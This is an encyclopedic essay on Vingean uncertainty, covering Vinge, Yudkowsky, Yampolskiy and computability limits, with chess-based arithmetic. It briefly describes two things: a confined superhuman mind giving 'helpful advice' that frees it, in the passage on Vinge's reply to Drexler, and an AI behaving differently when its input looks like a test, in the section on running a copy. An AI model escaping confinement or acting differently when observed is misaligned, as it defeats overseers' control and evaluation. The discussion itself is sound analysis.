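# Vingean uncertainty: predicting agents smarter than oneself

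## Where the idea comes from

Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of a capable agent's next move while being more sure of the outcome it will bring about. A club player facing the world chess champion, for example, cannot guess the champion's next move but has little doubt that she will lose. The term is named after Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write science fiction full-time, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. Vinge made a remark about fiction, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, turned into a general claim about minds of unequal ability.

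An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about an outcome, such as a person, a chess program or a company. That outcome is its goal. The domain is the set of situations and options in which the agent acts, and it can be as narrow as chess or as broad as the open world. The predictor is the less capable party who tries to predict the agent, and the skill gap is how much better the agent performs than the predictor in that domain. The skill gap depends on both the pair and the domain, so a beginner who can't predict a grandmaster at chess may be able to predict the same grandmaster at poker.

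### Campbell's letter

Vinge's first sale to an American magazine was "Bookworm, Run!", which *Analog* printed in March 1966. In a 2003 interview with *Strange Horizons*, he described it as a story about intelligence amplification, the use of technology to make an existing mind smarter. The natural sequel would have followed the first human to be amplified, but Vinge never wrote it. In his 1987 collection, *True Names and Other Dangers*, he recalled that he once tried something similar, and that the rejection letter from *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The passage is quoted at length in *Vinge's Law*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work where Yudkowsky and others wrote about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Some later retellings say the rejected manuscript was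 the sequel itself. Vinge's wording suggests it was a similar but separate story, though Campbell's objection applies to both.

Vinge concluded that writers should keep a superhuman character offstage. If the plot requires him to appear, the writer can show him as a child, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as Campbell had done in one of his stories. Vinge jokingly added an option that Campbell had missed, a superman who has gone senile.

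Writers had been following the rule long before Campbell wrote his letter. Chiang, in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*, traces the evasion back to J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), which critics generally count as the first fictional treatment of superhuman intelligence. Beresford's prodigy, Victor Stott, dies before he can do much. The evolved geniuses in Edmond Hamilton's "The Man Who Evolved" (1931) and John Taine's *Seeds of Life* die or degenerate before they can act on their plans to conquer humankind. The hero of Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) lasts longer because he is practical and learns to fight and make money. But the other superhumans he finds prefer to hide and have therefore left little mark on the world, and he and his companions finally choose death over a war with everyone else. In each story, the character dies or degenerates at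 about the point where the writer would have to work out what he does next.

### From a writer's problem to a limit on forecasting

Vinge also drew a larger lesson from the episode. In "Bookworm, Run!" he had extrapolated a technical trend until he reached a point past which he could not extrapolate. In the 1987 passage he called that point a singularity, where the world passes beyond human understanding. He told Blaschke that he had first used the word in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* puts its first appearance in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In a later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he explained the comparison to a black hole. Physics lets only a few kinds of information out of a black hole, and he thought that a world with superhuman minds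 would be about as closed to people living before it.

Vinge liked to illustrate the point with Mark Twain. If Twain were brought into the twenty-first century, much of it would surprise him, but he would understand it within a day or two because somebody could explain each invention to him. No explanation would work on a goldfish, and Vinge claimed that people would be in the goldfish's position when faced with superhuman minds. In his 1987 version of the comparison, the animal was a dog, which could not have predicted television.

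*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) extended the writer's difficulty to forecasting in general. Vinge expected technology to produce minds smarter than human ones within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Those minds would then drive further progress, including the making of still smarter minds. Any forecast of the period after that has to include what they would do, which Campbell had told him nobody could write, so existing models of the future "must be discarded". In Vinge's account, hard science fiction writers, who try to work out specific technical futures, had met this problem first. They had once been able to set the unimaginable millions of years in the future, when only galactic empires seemed to belong to superhuman beings. By 1993, he thought even interplanetary empires did.

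Vinge's arguments do not fully support this conclusion. About what would happen a month or two after the event, he wrote that he had "only analogies to point to", and the analogy he gave was the rise of humankind. Dogs and goldfish show that some gaps between minds are too wide for any explanation to cross, but not that the first machines past the human level will open a gap that wide. Vinge also argued that the change would be fast, since smarter minds would build their successors sooner, but that does not settle how much an observer could still understand.

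### Vinge's Law and the ways round it

Yudkowsky rephrased the part about fiction as Vinge's Law, which holds that a character cannot be convincingly much smarter than the author. To show how a brilliant general arrives at his plan, the author has to come up with the plan and with reasoning that holds up when a reader checks it. An author who could do both would be about as good a general as the character.

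The word "much" leaves room for some cheating, and Arbital reproduces three tricks from Yudkowsky's guide to writing intelligent characters. An author can go back and plant the means of escape in chapter three for a character who seems to improvise in chapter ten. An author can invent a puzzle along with its answer, so that the detective only meets cases she can solve, while the reader believes she takes them as they come. And an author can decree that a clever plan works, whereas outside fiction many such plans fail because of something nobody thought of. All three tricks depend on the author's control over the world of the story. Yudkowsky thinks they can make a character only somewhat smarter than the author's work alone would. The author still has to do some work, and he blames Hollywood's unconvincing geniuses on writers who try to do none.

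An author can also use time to write a character who thinks faster than he does. Larry Niven, another science fiction writer, observed that an author may spend months on a puzzle that the character then solves in seconds. A fast thinker is therefore much easier to write than a deep one, who may have ideas that the author could not reach in a lifetime. Vinge drew the same line in 1993, between "weak" superhumanity, which is a human-like mind running faster, and "strong" superhumanity, which he found hard to describe at all. He suggested imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed, and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence rested on the weak kind. The line is probably less clean than the dog example suggests. A month of human thought finds things that a minute of it misses, so speed adds some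 depth, up to the limit of what that kind of mind can reach. Vinge's Law applies with full force only past that limit.

Vinge mostly set his own novels in worlds where the problem could not arise. He described two ways of doing this to Blaschke. One is a disaster that sets technology back to a level an author can describe. The other is the "Zones of Thought" in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which make superhuman intelligence impossible in certain regions of the galaxy. He admitted to Lightspeed that this was a magical assumption. In the same interview, he credited Charles Stross with the most courageous attempt to write about such a future directly. Stross's *Accelerando* follows events decade by decade into the 2070s, and according to Vinge, Stross said that by that point he was no longer seriously claiming that things would be like this.

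### The objection that authors always write what they have not lived

In March 2025, James Wallace Harris, on his blog Classics of Science Fiction, called the reasoning behind Campbell's letter silly. He takes the reasoning to be that nobody can describe superintelligence because nobody has experienced it. Harris argues that this standard would have left Campbell with nothing to publish, yet Campbell ran stories about space travel decades before NASA and about atomic bombs before 1945. Harris adds that people cannot know what it is like to be a dog, but they can study a dog's senses and work out what it perceives. An author could likewise ask what a superhuman character can perceive and what follows from that. Campbell himself had already published A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, which features superhuman intelligence.

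The comparison with rockets is weaker than it looks, because a story about a flight to the moon doesn't need a working engine, but a story that shows a superhuman strategist at work needs the strategy, and a reader who knows the subject can judge it. An author can report that a character proved a famous conjecture and leave out the proof, and Harris's best examples take this approach. In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation turns the janitor Charlie Gordon into a genius who learns languages and has great academic success, but Harris places him at the top of the existing human range. Nancy Kress's engineered people in *Beggars in Spain* need less sleep, so they have more hours to learn and work, the kind of advantage that Niven found easy to write. Harris advises authors to imagine slight improvements on present humans, and he concedes that Arthur C. Clarke's transformed humans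 were almost impossible to imagine.

Taken literally, then, Campbell's letter is wrong, and Harris is right that people can write stories about minds better than their own. Harris's examples do not refute the narrower claim that an author can describe what a far smarter character achieves but cannot supply the thinking behind it.

### From characters to machines

Yudkowsky carried that narrower claim over to AI in several steps. In September 2007 he published an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research organisation concerned with AI risk. It sorted talk about the Singularity into three schools and gave each a moderate "core" claim and an extreme "strong" one. He named Vinge's school the Event Horizon. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim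 is that only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman mind would do, so everything afterwards is "absolutely unpredictable". The example was now a machine, the IBM chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. According to the argument, a person must play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move.

Yudkowsky did not share this view. He placed himself in another school, the Intelligence Explosion, with the statistician I. J. Good, who argued that smarter minds would build still smarter ones in a runaway process. Yudkowsky also remarked that the strong claims of the three schools tend to contradict one another. His school conflicts with Vinge's because it predicts what smarter minds will do, which is quickly improve themselves.

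Yudkowsky gave his own account a year later, in two posts that the archive GreaterWrong dates to 24 and 25 October 2008. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), he wrote that he cannot predict a stronger chess player's moves against him but can predict that he will lose. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he asked what it could mean to call Kasparov a better player than some lesser grandmaster when he would guess the same moves for both. He answered that the belief is about the outcome of the game, so a draw or a loss for Kasparov would count against it.

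By June 2012, *Event Horizon Thesis*, a page on the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, contained both halves of the idea. It presents Vinge's claim and the argument that anyone who could always predict a superintelligence would be superintelligent too. It also explains that this argument does not rule out all predictions, because someone who knows a superintelligence's goals can expect it to reach them somehow.

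The Arbital pages, from about 2015, gave separate names to three parts of the idea. Vinge's Law concerns what an author can write in fiction. Vinge's Principle concerns real agents, and holds that where perfect play is out of reach, a less capable agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more capable one, since a person who could predict them all could play as well by copying them. The condition is needed because a person can learn the best moves in a domain as small as tic-tac-toe, where even a superhuman player could not surprise her. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines the term as a state of belief in which confidence about the agent's actions goes down as confidence about the final outcome goes up. Arbital does not always keep the names distinct, and the one-line summary of Vinge's Law on that page is really a statement of the Principle.

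Vinge's Principle and Vingean uncertainty both differ from Vinge's Law. The tricks that soften the Law all rely on an author's control over the world of the story, and a forecaster facing a real chess program has no such control. But she can predict that the program will win without naming its moves, whereas a novelist has to write the scene. The Principle alone also doesn't produce Vingean uncertainty. Someone who watches a master play an unfamiliar board game, without knowing what counts as winning, can predict neither the moves nor the outcome. The Principle holds for this spectator, but Vingean uncertainty also includes confidence about the result, which requires knowing both the master's goal and the master's skill.

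### Where Yudkowsky parts from Vinge

The two men agree that nobody can foresee a smarter agent's moves. Vinge went further, telling Blaschke that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" and Lightspeed that it is "fundamentally unintelligible". The Arbital page on Vingean uncertainty explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves, and gives Deep Blue as a counterexample. Its programmers had to give up foreseeing the program's moves to make it play better than they could, but they still knew that it would try to win.

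In practice Vinge was closer to this position than his slogans suggest. In 1993 he argued against a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler to confine superhuman machines and use only results that people had examined. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge does not know what the advice would be, but he predicts the escape because the prisoner wants to get out and has such a large advantage. This is Vingean uncertainty, though Vinge did not call it that. It is also the easy case, because the prisoner's mind is only faster and an author can imagine himself in the same position.

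A friend in robotics also led Vinge to qualify his claim that the future would be unintelligible. The friend accepted the rest of Vinge's predictions, but thought the future would be intelligible to anyone whose own intelligence rose along with the rest, and said he meant to be one of those people. Vinge told the story to Lightspeed and agreed that the new world would make sense to people who had amplified their own minds. On that reading, "unintelligible" describes the skill gap between a particular observer and the minds around him.

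The remaining difference between Vinge and Yudkowsky is mostly about goals. In the chess examples, the rules fix the stronger player's goal. The future Vinge described includes minds that copy and merge parts of themselves, and he doubted that the old frame of good and evil would fit them. A forecaster who does not know what such a mind wants cannot infer what it will bring about from its capability alone. The 2012 LessWrong entry already includes this condition, since it allows the prediction of success "if we can predict what a superintelligence's goals will be".

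## Why predicting every move would take equal skill

Vinge's Principle rests on the argument that anyone who can predict a player's every move can play as well as that player by copying those moves. This argument holds only under certain unstated conditions. If one of these conditions fails, people may be able to predict an agent that outplays them.

### The copying argument step by step

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses Deep Blue as its example. With a club player as the predictor, the argument runs as follows.

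1. Deep Blue plays chess better than the club player does.
2. Suppose that, in every position, the club player could name the move Deep Blue would make.
3. She could then make that move herself whenever the position came up in one of her own games.
4. Anyone who makes Deep Blue's move in every position plays as well as Deep Blue.
5. So the club player would play as well as Deep Blue, which contradicts the starting point.
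6. Therefore there are positions in which she cannot name Deep Blue's move.

The argument applies equally to a beginner trying to predict the club player, so it does not depend on Deep Blue being a machine or better than every human.

In chess, anyone who can name a move can also make it. This isn't true in some other domains, such as tennis, where a spectator may know exactly which serve a champion is about to hit and still be unable to hit it. So the argument applies only to skill at choosing moves, and only when the agents have the same options.

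The club player must mispredict Deep Blue's move in some positions, and her errors must together be bad enough to account for the whole difference in strength. If her wrong predictions were always as good as Deep Blue's actual moves, she could play her predictions and be as strong as Deep Blue. A few errors may be enough, since a single blunder can lose a game.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presented the argument as a formal impossibility result for AI. He defined unpredictability as people's inability to foresee, exactly and every time, which actions an intelligent system will choose, even when they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence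 is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions. Yampolskiy repeated the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

Yampolskiy's proof is the copying argument with general intelligence in place of chess strength, and the substitution weakens it. Chess strength is the ability to choose good moves, so two players who would always make the same moves are equally strong. Intelligence is harder to equate with decisions. Someone who read a superintelligence's decisions off a printout could make all the same decisions, but few people would call her as smart as the system that produced them. The contradiction follows only if the person works out the decisions by her own thinking, and the proof does not state that condition.

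The proof also requires the predictor to predict every decision, because someone who predicts only most of them need not be as smart as the system. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that unpredictability limits how well "better-than-random statistical analysis" can do but does not make it impossible.

Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", which does not follow from the proof. A person can be certain that a system will never do something without knowing what it will do instead. An engineer who has checked that a chess program chooses only from a list of legal moves knows that it will never make an illegal one, even if she cannot predict which legal move it will choose. Complete safety may be impossible for other reasons, but to draw his conclusion from the proof, Yampolskiy would also have to assume that nobody can rule out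 a harmful action without predicting the actual one.

### Exactness and coverage

The copying argument works only if the club player can predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position, in time to use the prediction, and without Deep Blue's own machinery.

Her predictions need to be exact because she has to play a specific move. If she can narrow Deep Blue's choice to three moves, she still has to pick one, and picking well among plausible moves is much of what separates strong players from weak ones. A prediction that Deep Blue will soon trade queens helps her even less, though it may be correct and useful to a commentator.

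The club player's predictions must cover many positions because her opponents won't play a fixed sequence of moves. Anyone can look up the six games of the 1997 match between Deep Blue and Kasparov and recite every move the machine made, but that makes nobody a champion, since the next opponent will soon play something that Kasparov didn't. Similarly, someone who has memorised the stored opening moves that a chess program plays before it starts calculating can predict the program perfectly for ten moves or so, but not after that. The club player doesn't need to predict Deep Blue in every legal position, only in those that could come up while she was playing its moves, but that is still far more positions than anybody could memorise.

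### Running the program by hand

In a comment on Arbital, a reader objected that Deep Blue was a program, and a person can carry out a program's instructions with pencil and paper. The reader wondered whether Deep Blue was better than people at chess or merely faster.

According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second in searches longer than a minute during the 1997 match. A three-minute search at that speed covers about 23 billion positions. A person who examined one position every second, without sleeping, would need about 720 years to find a single move. In practice it would take even longer, because the machine scored positions by looking for roughly 8,000 patterns, which a person could not do in a second.

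Under tournament rules, then, she would finish the prediction seven centuries too late to play the move. With no clock, she could predict Deep Blue, but the same calculation would let her play as well as Deep Blue, so her ability to predict and her ability to play rise together, as the copying argument requires. Whether the reader is right to call Deep Blue merely faster depends on whether speed is part of skill. In chess it is, because the rules include a clock. By the same reasoning, an observer with enough time could reconstruct every decision of a mind with Vinge's "weak" superhumanity, which is human-like and only runs faster, though usually long after the decision had taken effect.

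Calculating by hand would still not guarantee a correct prediction of Deep Blue's move. Deep Blue divided its search among more than 500 processors, and Campbell and his co-designers note that the search was not deterministic, because small timing differences affected which processor did which job. Two runs from the same position could therefore end in different moves. So although predicting every move takes at least equal skill, a second Deep Blue, as strong as the first, would sometimes have predicted it wrongly.

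### Running a copy

Deep Blue's programmers could predict its moves much more easily by running the program on another machine than by working with pencil and paper. A faster machine would produce each move before Deep Blue did. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, treat it as obvious that a modern computer can get a program's result before an older one does.

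Arbital's version of the argument allows for prediction with a machine by including the words "without machine aid". Deep Blue's programmers gave up foreseeing its moves in their own heads, but they could still find out what it would do. The club player with a copy of Deep Blue beside her also fits the copying argument, because together they play as well as Deep Blue. The argument is best applied to whatever does the predicting, whether a person, a machine or a person using a machine. If it predicts every move, it can play at the same level.

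Engineers can train a neural network on records of a master's games to predict her next move. The network may reach her moves by a quite different route than her brain does, but if it predicted her move in every position, it would have her skill, and anyone could beat her usual opponents by playing its predictions. In practice, such a network makes errors, and most of them make it weaker than the master. Some might make it slightly steadier, since a network that always predicts her most usual move will leave out her occasional slips.

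A copy of a chess program is a good guide to its moves because the program's input is so small. Programmers can reproduce the board, the clock and the rules, which make up nearly all of its situation. An AI that acts in the open world receives messages, documents and replies from people, and its tenth action depends on how the world responded to the first nine. Testers have to invent those responses for a copy, and once the invented responses differ from the real ones, the copy's later actions address a situation that will never arise.

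The copy may also behave differently because it is being tested. If a system acts one way when its input looks like a test and another way when it doesn't, even a thousand test runs will show only how it acts in tests. Training could produce such a difference by accident, without the AI intending to deceive anyone. The testers could remove the difference completely by connecting the copy to the real world, but its actions would then have real effects and would no longer be a forecast. Running a copy therefore forecasts an AI's behaviour only to the extent that the copy receives the same inputs and responds to them in the same way.

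### How much room partial prediction leaves

The copying argument puts a limit on perfect prediction. It has no bearing on how close to perfect a weaker player can come.

Arbital points out that even the least skilled predictor can make a calibrated forecast, meaning that events she gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. If Deep Blue has twenty legal moves, she can give each of them 5%, but this forecast is almost useless. A club player can do much better because she can see that many legal moves lose a piece for nothing.

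Suppose she predicts Deep Blue's next move correctly nine times out of ten. In a game where it makes 40 moves, she will get about 36 right. Her chance of getting all 40 right is 0.9 to the 40th power, or about 1.5%. If she is right only half the time, the chance falls to about one in a trillion.

| Chance of naming each move | Moves right out of 40, on average | Chance of naming all 40 |
|---|---|---|
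| 50% | 20 | about 1 in a trillion |
| 90% | 36 | about 1.5% |
| 99% | 39 or 40 | about 67% |

To have an even chance of predicting the whole game, she would need to be right about 98.3% of the time on each move.

These figures assume that misses are independent. Real misses probably cluster in complicated games, so she would predict more whole games than the table implies and do worse in the rest. The figures also assume that she sees each new position before she guesses again. If she had to predict the whole game in advance, one miss would usually make her later predictions useless, because they would be for positions that never occurred. At 90% accuracy, she would make about nine correct predictions on average before the first miss. She would also have to predict the opponent's moves.

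This arithmetic doesn't depend on a skill gap. It applies equally to predicting a friend's next forty lunch choices. Long sequences are hard to predict even when each step is easy to predict, so failing to predict a whole plan is weak evidence that the planner is clever.

High accuracy doesn't imply a small gap in strength either. A club player who predicts 90% of a stronger player's moves still gets four wrong per game, and if those moves decide the game, she will lose every time. How often weak and strong players choose the same move has to be measured, because the copying argument doesn't determine it.

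### Unpredictable without being smarter

If Deep Blue is the better player, the club player cannot predict all its moves. But a player whose moves she cannot predict is not necessarily better than she is.

A player can be hard to predict without being stronger. If she rolls dice to choose among twenty legal moves, nobody can predict her more than one time in twenty on average, and she will lose to almost everyone. Two equally strong players can also keep surprising each other when several moves are equally good. A program that is weaker overall may surprise people too, if it searches moves they rarely consider.

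Even very simple programs can be unpredictable. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) recalled his surprise in the early 1980s at finding that tiny programs that apply simple rules repeatedly can produce great complexity. He thought engineers had rarely noticed this because they pick programs whose behaviour they can easily foresee.

A system can be hard to predict without being intelligent. Langton's ant, for example, is an imaginary ant on an endless grid of black and white squares. It turns right on a black square and left on a white one, then changes the square's colour and steps forward. Its path looks random for about 10,000 steps, after which it repeats a 104-step pattern that carries it off in a straight line forever. Zwirn (2023) reports in *Explaining Emergence* that nobody has proved that this must happen, and that a mathematician who had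 never seen the ant would have to simulate it to find out where it goes. Yet the ant has only two rules, has no goal and does nothing well. Someone who finds a system unpredictable therefore needs other evidence, such as a record of wins, before concluding that it is smarter than she is.

### Rice's theorem

Yampolskiy lists two results from the theory of computation alongside his own proof. One is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. According to the theorem, no single method can correctly answer a question about program behaviour, such as whether a program will ever print the number 7, for every program. The only exceptions are trivial questions, where the answer is the same for all programs.

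The theorem covers all programs, regardless of how they compare with whoever is trying to predict them. A superintelligence that worked by computation would face the same limit as a person, even when examining programs far simpler than itself. The limit also remains however much time the predictor has, whereas a person with enough time could calculate Deep Blue's moves by hand.

However, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. A person may still be able to answer the question for a particular program. If a chess program must move before its clock runs out, for example, she can find its next move by running it and waiting. Yampolskiy quotes Rahwan and Cebrian, who wrote that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church had shown it to be impossible to ensure that an algorithm has certain properties "without actually running said algorithm". This is misleading because people prove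 things about particular programs without running them, and because running a program cannot always settle the question, since a program that has not yet stopped may or may not stop later. Engineers can also choose to write only programs whose behaviour they can check.

### Computational irreducibility

The other result is Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. His main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, a row of black and white cells changes step by step, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Under rule 254, the black area spreads steadily, so anyone can predict the row after a million steps. Under rule 30, the pattern looks random, and nobody knows a formula for skipping ahead to a later row.

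Wolfram (2002), in *A New Kind of Science*, calls a system irreducible when there is no way to predict it "except by going through almost as many steps of computation" as the system takes. He distinguishes this from the undecidability behind Rice's theorem, which concerns the final outcome after perhaps infinitely many steps, such as whether a pattern will eventually die out. Irreducibility applies even to a fixed number of steps, where the answer can always be computed and the only difficulty is the work required.

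Zwirn and Delahaye tried to make Wolfram's informal definition exact. They worked with functions that give a result for each whole number n, such as the state of an automaton after n steps. They call a function irreducible if every program that computes the nth result has to pass through something close to all the earlier results. They proved that no program can compute the nth result of such a function faster than the quickest program that lists all the results in order. The definition has to cover every n at once, because for any single n there is always a very fast program that simply prints the answer. This matters for chess, which has a finite number of positions, so in principle a gigantic table could list Deep Blue's move in each.

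Zwirn and Delahaye also show that no general-purpose predictor can take any program and always give its output after much less computation than the program itself needs. Their proof uses a universal machine, which can run any other machine's program. Some tasks can be done in slightly more than n² steps but provably not in n² steps, where n is the length of the input. A universal machine that ran every program in far fewer steps than the program normally takes would finish some of these tasks faster than is possible. This result is the closest thing in the theory to a predictor who is short of computing power. However, the limit is on steps, so a predictor with a faster computer can take just as many steps as the program and still finish first.

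It is also hard to show that a given system is irreducible. Zwirn writes that nobody has yet done this rigorously, under his definition, for Langton's ant or for the automaton called rule 110. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, had described rule 110 as proven irreducible because it can carry out any computation a computer can. The disagreement is largely about which definition to use. For most other rules, nobody knows whether they are irreducible. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) argues that these systems surprise people because nobody knows whether shortcuts exist or how to search for them systematically.

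Israeli and Goldenfeld also found that an irreducible system can be predictable in outline. They grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks, gave each block a single colour and looked for another rule that predicted the blocks. For example, rule 146 looks random cell by cell, but if the cells are grouped in threes and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow the simple rule 128. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 rules, though some of the results are trivial, including one for rule 110 in which every block turns white after the first step. An observer of rule 146 can therefore be wrong about single cells and right about large areas. Her confidence comes from the structure of the rule, and attributing goals to the automaton would add nothing.

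Irreducibility does not require a smarter agent, because it can arise in a system as simple as rule 30, a table with eight entries. The copying argument would hold even without irreducibility. If somebody found a shortcut that gave Deep Blue's moves with a thousandth of the computation, they could use it to play chess at Deep Blue's level.

### Legg's limit on predictors

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), by the computer scientist Shane Legg, is closer to the copying argument because it compares a predictor with the thing it predicts. Legg considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg measured the complexity of a sequence or predictor by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

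His central step is to build a sequence that a given predictor always gets wrong. A program runs the predictor, writes the digit it doesn't predict, and repeats this for each following digit without end. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor it contains, so every predictor gets every digit wrong on some sequence about as complex as itself. Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses doesn't help, because the program can write whichever digit the predictor assigns a lower probability.

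So a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. Legg shows that such predictors exist, but above a certain level of complexity, which he puts at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of mathematical system, nobody can prove that any particular program is one of them. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces the conflict between making a predictor universal and making it one a computer can run back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

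Legg's contrary program is better than the predictor at guessing digits. It wins every round because it contains a copy of the predictor and so can predict it perfectly. But it may be useless at everything else, and its length doesn't measure its skill. A long sequence can also be easy to predict, such as Legg's example of a long random string followed by nothing but 0s, which a program that always guesses 0 will eventually predict without error. Every sequence that a program can generate also has at least one predictor that is no more complex than the sequence, give or take a small constant. This predictor is the generating program itself, with an instruction to run it one digit ahead.

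A program's length also matters much less when the predictor has unlimited time. Legg describes one short predictor that tries all programs up to a certain length, raises the limit as more digits arrive and predicts with a program that has matched every digit so far. It eventually learns every sequence whose nth digit some program can compute in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, which includes any sequence that a real machine could keep producing. The sequence that defeats this predictor takes even longer to compute, because generating it requires running the predictor. Legg notes that his limit on simple predictors applies again when complexity includes computing time, because the program that generates the defeating sequence needs hardly more time than the predictor.

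## What can still be predicted, and how surprise should change the forecast

A club player who expects Kasparov to beat a lesser grandmaster would still guess the same moves for both men. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky treats her belief that Kasparov is better as a prediction about the results of their games.

She thinks Kasparov is more likely to win than to draw or lose to Mr. G, and the better she thinks Kasparov is, the more probability she gives to his winning. "Kasparov wins" is vague because it fits an enormous number of final positions, but it is still a real prediction because an enormous number of other positions would contradict it.

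One game tests the forecast only weakly. Suppose an observer thinks Kasparov will win 50% of his games against Mr. G, draw 40% and lose 10%, while her friend thinks the two men are equals, who would each win 25% and draw the rest. Each Kasparov win is twice as likely on her view as on her friend's, each draw is 0.8 times as likely and each loss 0.4 times. If Kasparov wins five games out of ten, draws four and loses one, the results favour her view by about 5 to 1 (2⁵ × 0.8⁴ × 0.4). She and her friend can settle their disagreement this way without getting better at chess.

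### The drive to the airport

In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will go at each junction, but he is sure it will reach the airport. He would be just as sure if the friend lived in a different part of the city and had to take a completely different route.

The passenger can predict the arrival without predicting any of the turns or even knowing where the drive starts. Predictions don't usually work this way. To predict where the planets will be, Yudkowsky says, one would normally start from where they are now and run a model forward. Some problems have a shortcut. If a coin shows heads and someone flips it over once a minute, we know it will show heads again after a hundred minutes without imagining each step. But that shortcut also predicts the steps along the way, such as the face after 37 minutes, which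 the passenger's method does not.

The passenger does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. He can know that his friend knows the city without knowing any of its streets himself.

### The random imitator

Arbital makes the difference between predicting moves and predicting outcomes more precise with an imagined player called RandomBlue, a random imitator of Deep Blue.

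1. The club player looks at the position and gives each of Deep Blue's legal moves a probability, say 60% for a rook move, 30% for a bishop move and 10% shared among the rest.
2. The imitator picks a move at random, using those probabilities.
3. The opponent replies, and the club player gives new probabilities, as if Deep Blue were about to move in the new position.
4. The imitator picks again, and so on until the game ends.

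On every turn, the club player makes the same forecast for the imitator's next move as for Deep Blue's. But if she played them, she would expect to lose to Deep Blue and would have a good chance against the imitator.

Suppose a game has ten critical moves, a player who misses any of them loses, and the club player gives the right move a probability of 60% each time. The imitator, which picks moves according to her probabilities, will find six of the ten on average and all ten with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The club player still expects the expert to win, and she is right to, because the expert has a long record of finding such moves. The 40% she gives to other moves reflects her own ignorance about which move is best. The expert doesn't share that ignorance, but the imitator makes mistakes because of it.

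These numbers make the club player's predictions a little too good. If she gave the right move a 60% probability every time, she could find all ten herself by always playing the move she thought most likely, and by the copying argument she would be as good as the expert in that game. A more realistic club player might give 60% to her favourite move and 40% to one rival, with the favourite right six times in ten and the rival right the other four. If she always played her favourite, she would find all ten right moves about 0.6% of the time. The imitator sometimes picks the rival when the favourite is right, so it would be right 52% of the time on each move (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and would find all ten only about 0.14% of the time.

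### Why a perfect reasoner would see no difference

The club player's beliefs are inconsistent. Multiplying her probabilities for each move in a possible game, including the opponent's replies, gives the probability of that game, and the rules determine who wins it. Her beliefs about single moves therefore imply a chance that Deep Blue will win and the same chance for the imitator, but she gives the two players very different chances.

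She can hold both beliefs because she can't do the calculation. Arbital attributes this to her not being logically omniscient, meaning that she doesn't know every consequence of what she already believes. A logically omniscient spectator would know which moves win in every position. If she thought Deep Blue was strong, she would give nearly all her probability to those moves, so an imitator using her probabilities would play winning moves too.

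Similarly, near the end of a game, once the club player sees that Deep Blue has a forced checkmate in two moves, she is almost certain that it will play it. The imitator then becomes almost as dangerous as Deep Blue.

Deep Blue's past results are much better evidence about who will win than the club player's opinion of each move, so she should not lower her forecast to the imitator's poor chances just to match her move probabilities. Until she can calculate as well as Deep Blue, she is better off keeping both the forecast and the move probabilities, even though they are not quite consistent.

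### What a surprising move tells an observer

If Deep Blue makes a move that the club player thought unlikely, she should expect to do worse than she did before the move, but if the imitator makes the same move, she should expect to win sooner.

Suppose the move gives up a queen for no visible reason. The club player thinks the sacrifice has a 5% chance of being brilliant and a 95% chance of being a blunder. She expects Deep Blue to play it 90% of the time if it is brilliant and 1% of the time if it is a blunder. Before the move, she therefore gives Deep Blue about a 5.5% chance of playing it (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01). Once Deep Blue has played it, her probability that it is brilliant rises from 5% to 0.045 / 0.0545, or about 83%.

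| Who plays the sacrifice | Chance of playing it if brilliant | Chance of playing it if a blunder | Chance that it is brilliant, once played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 90% | 1% | 83% |
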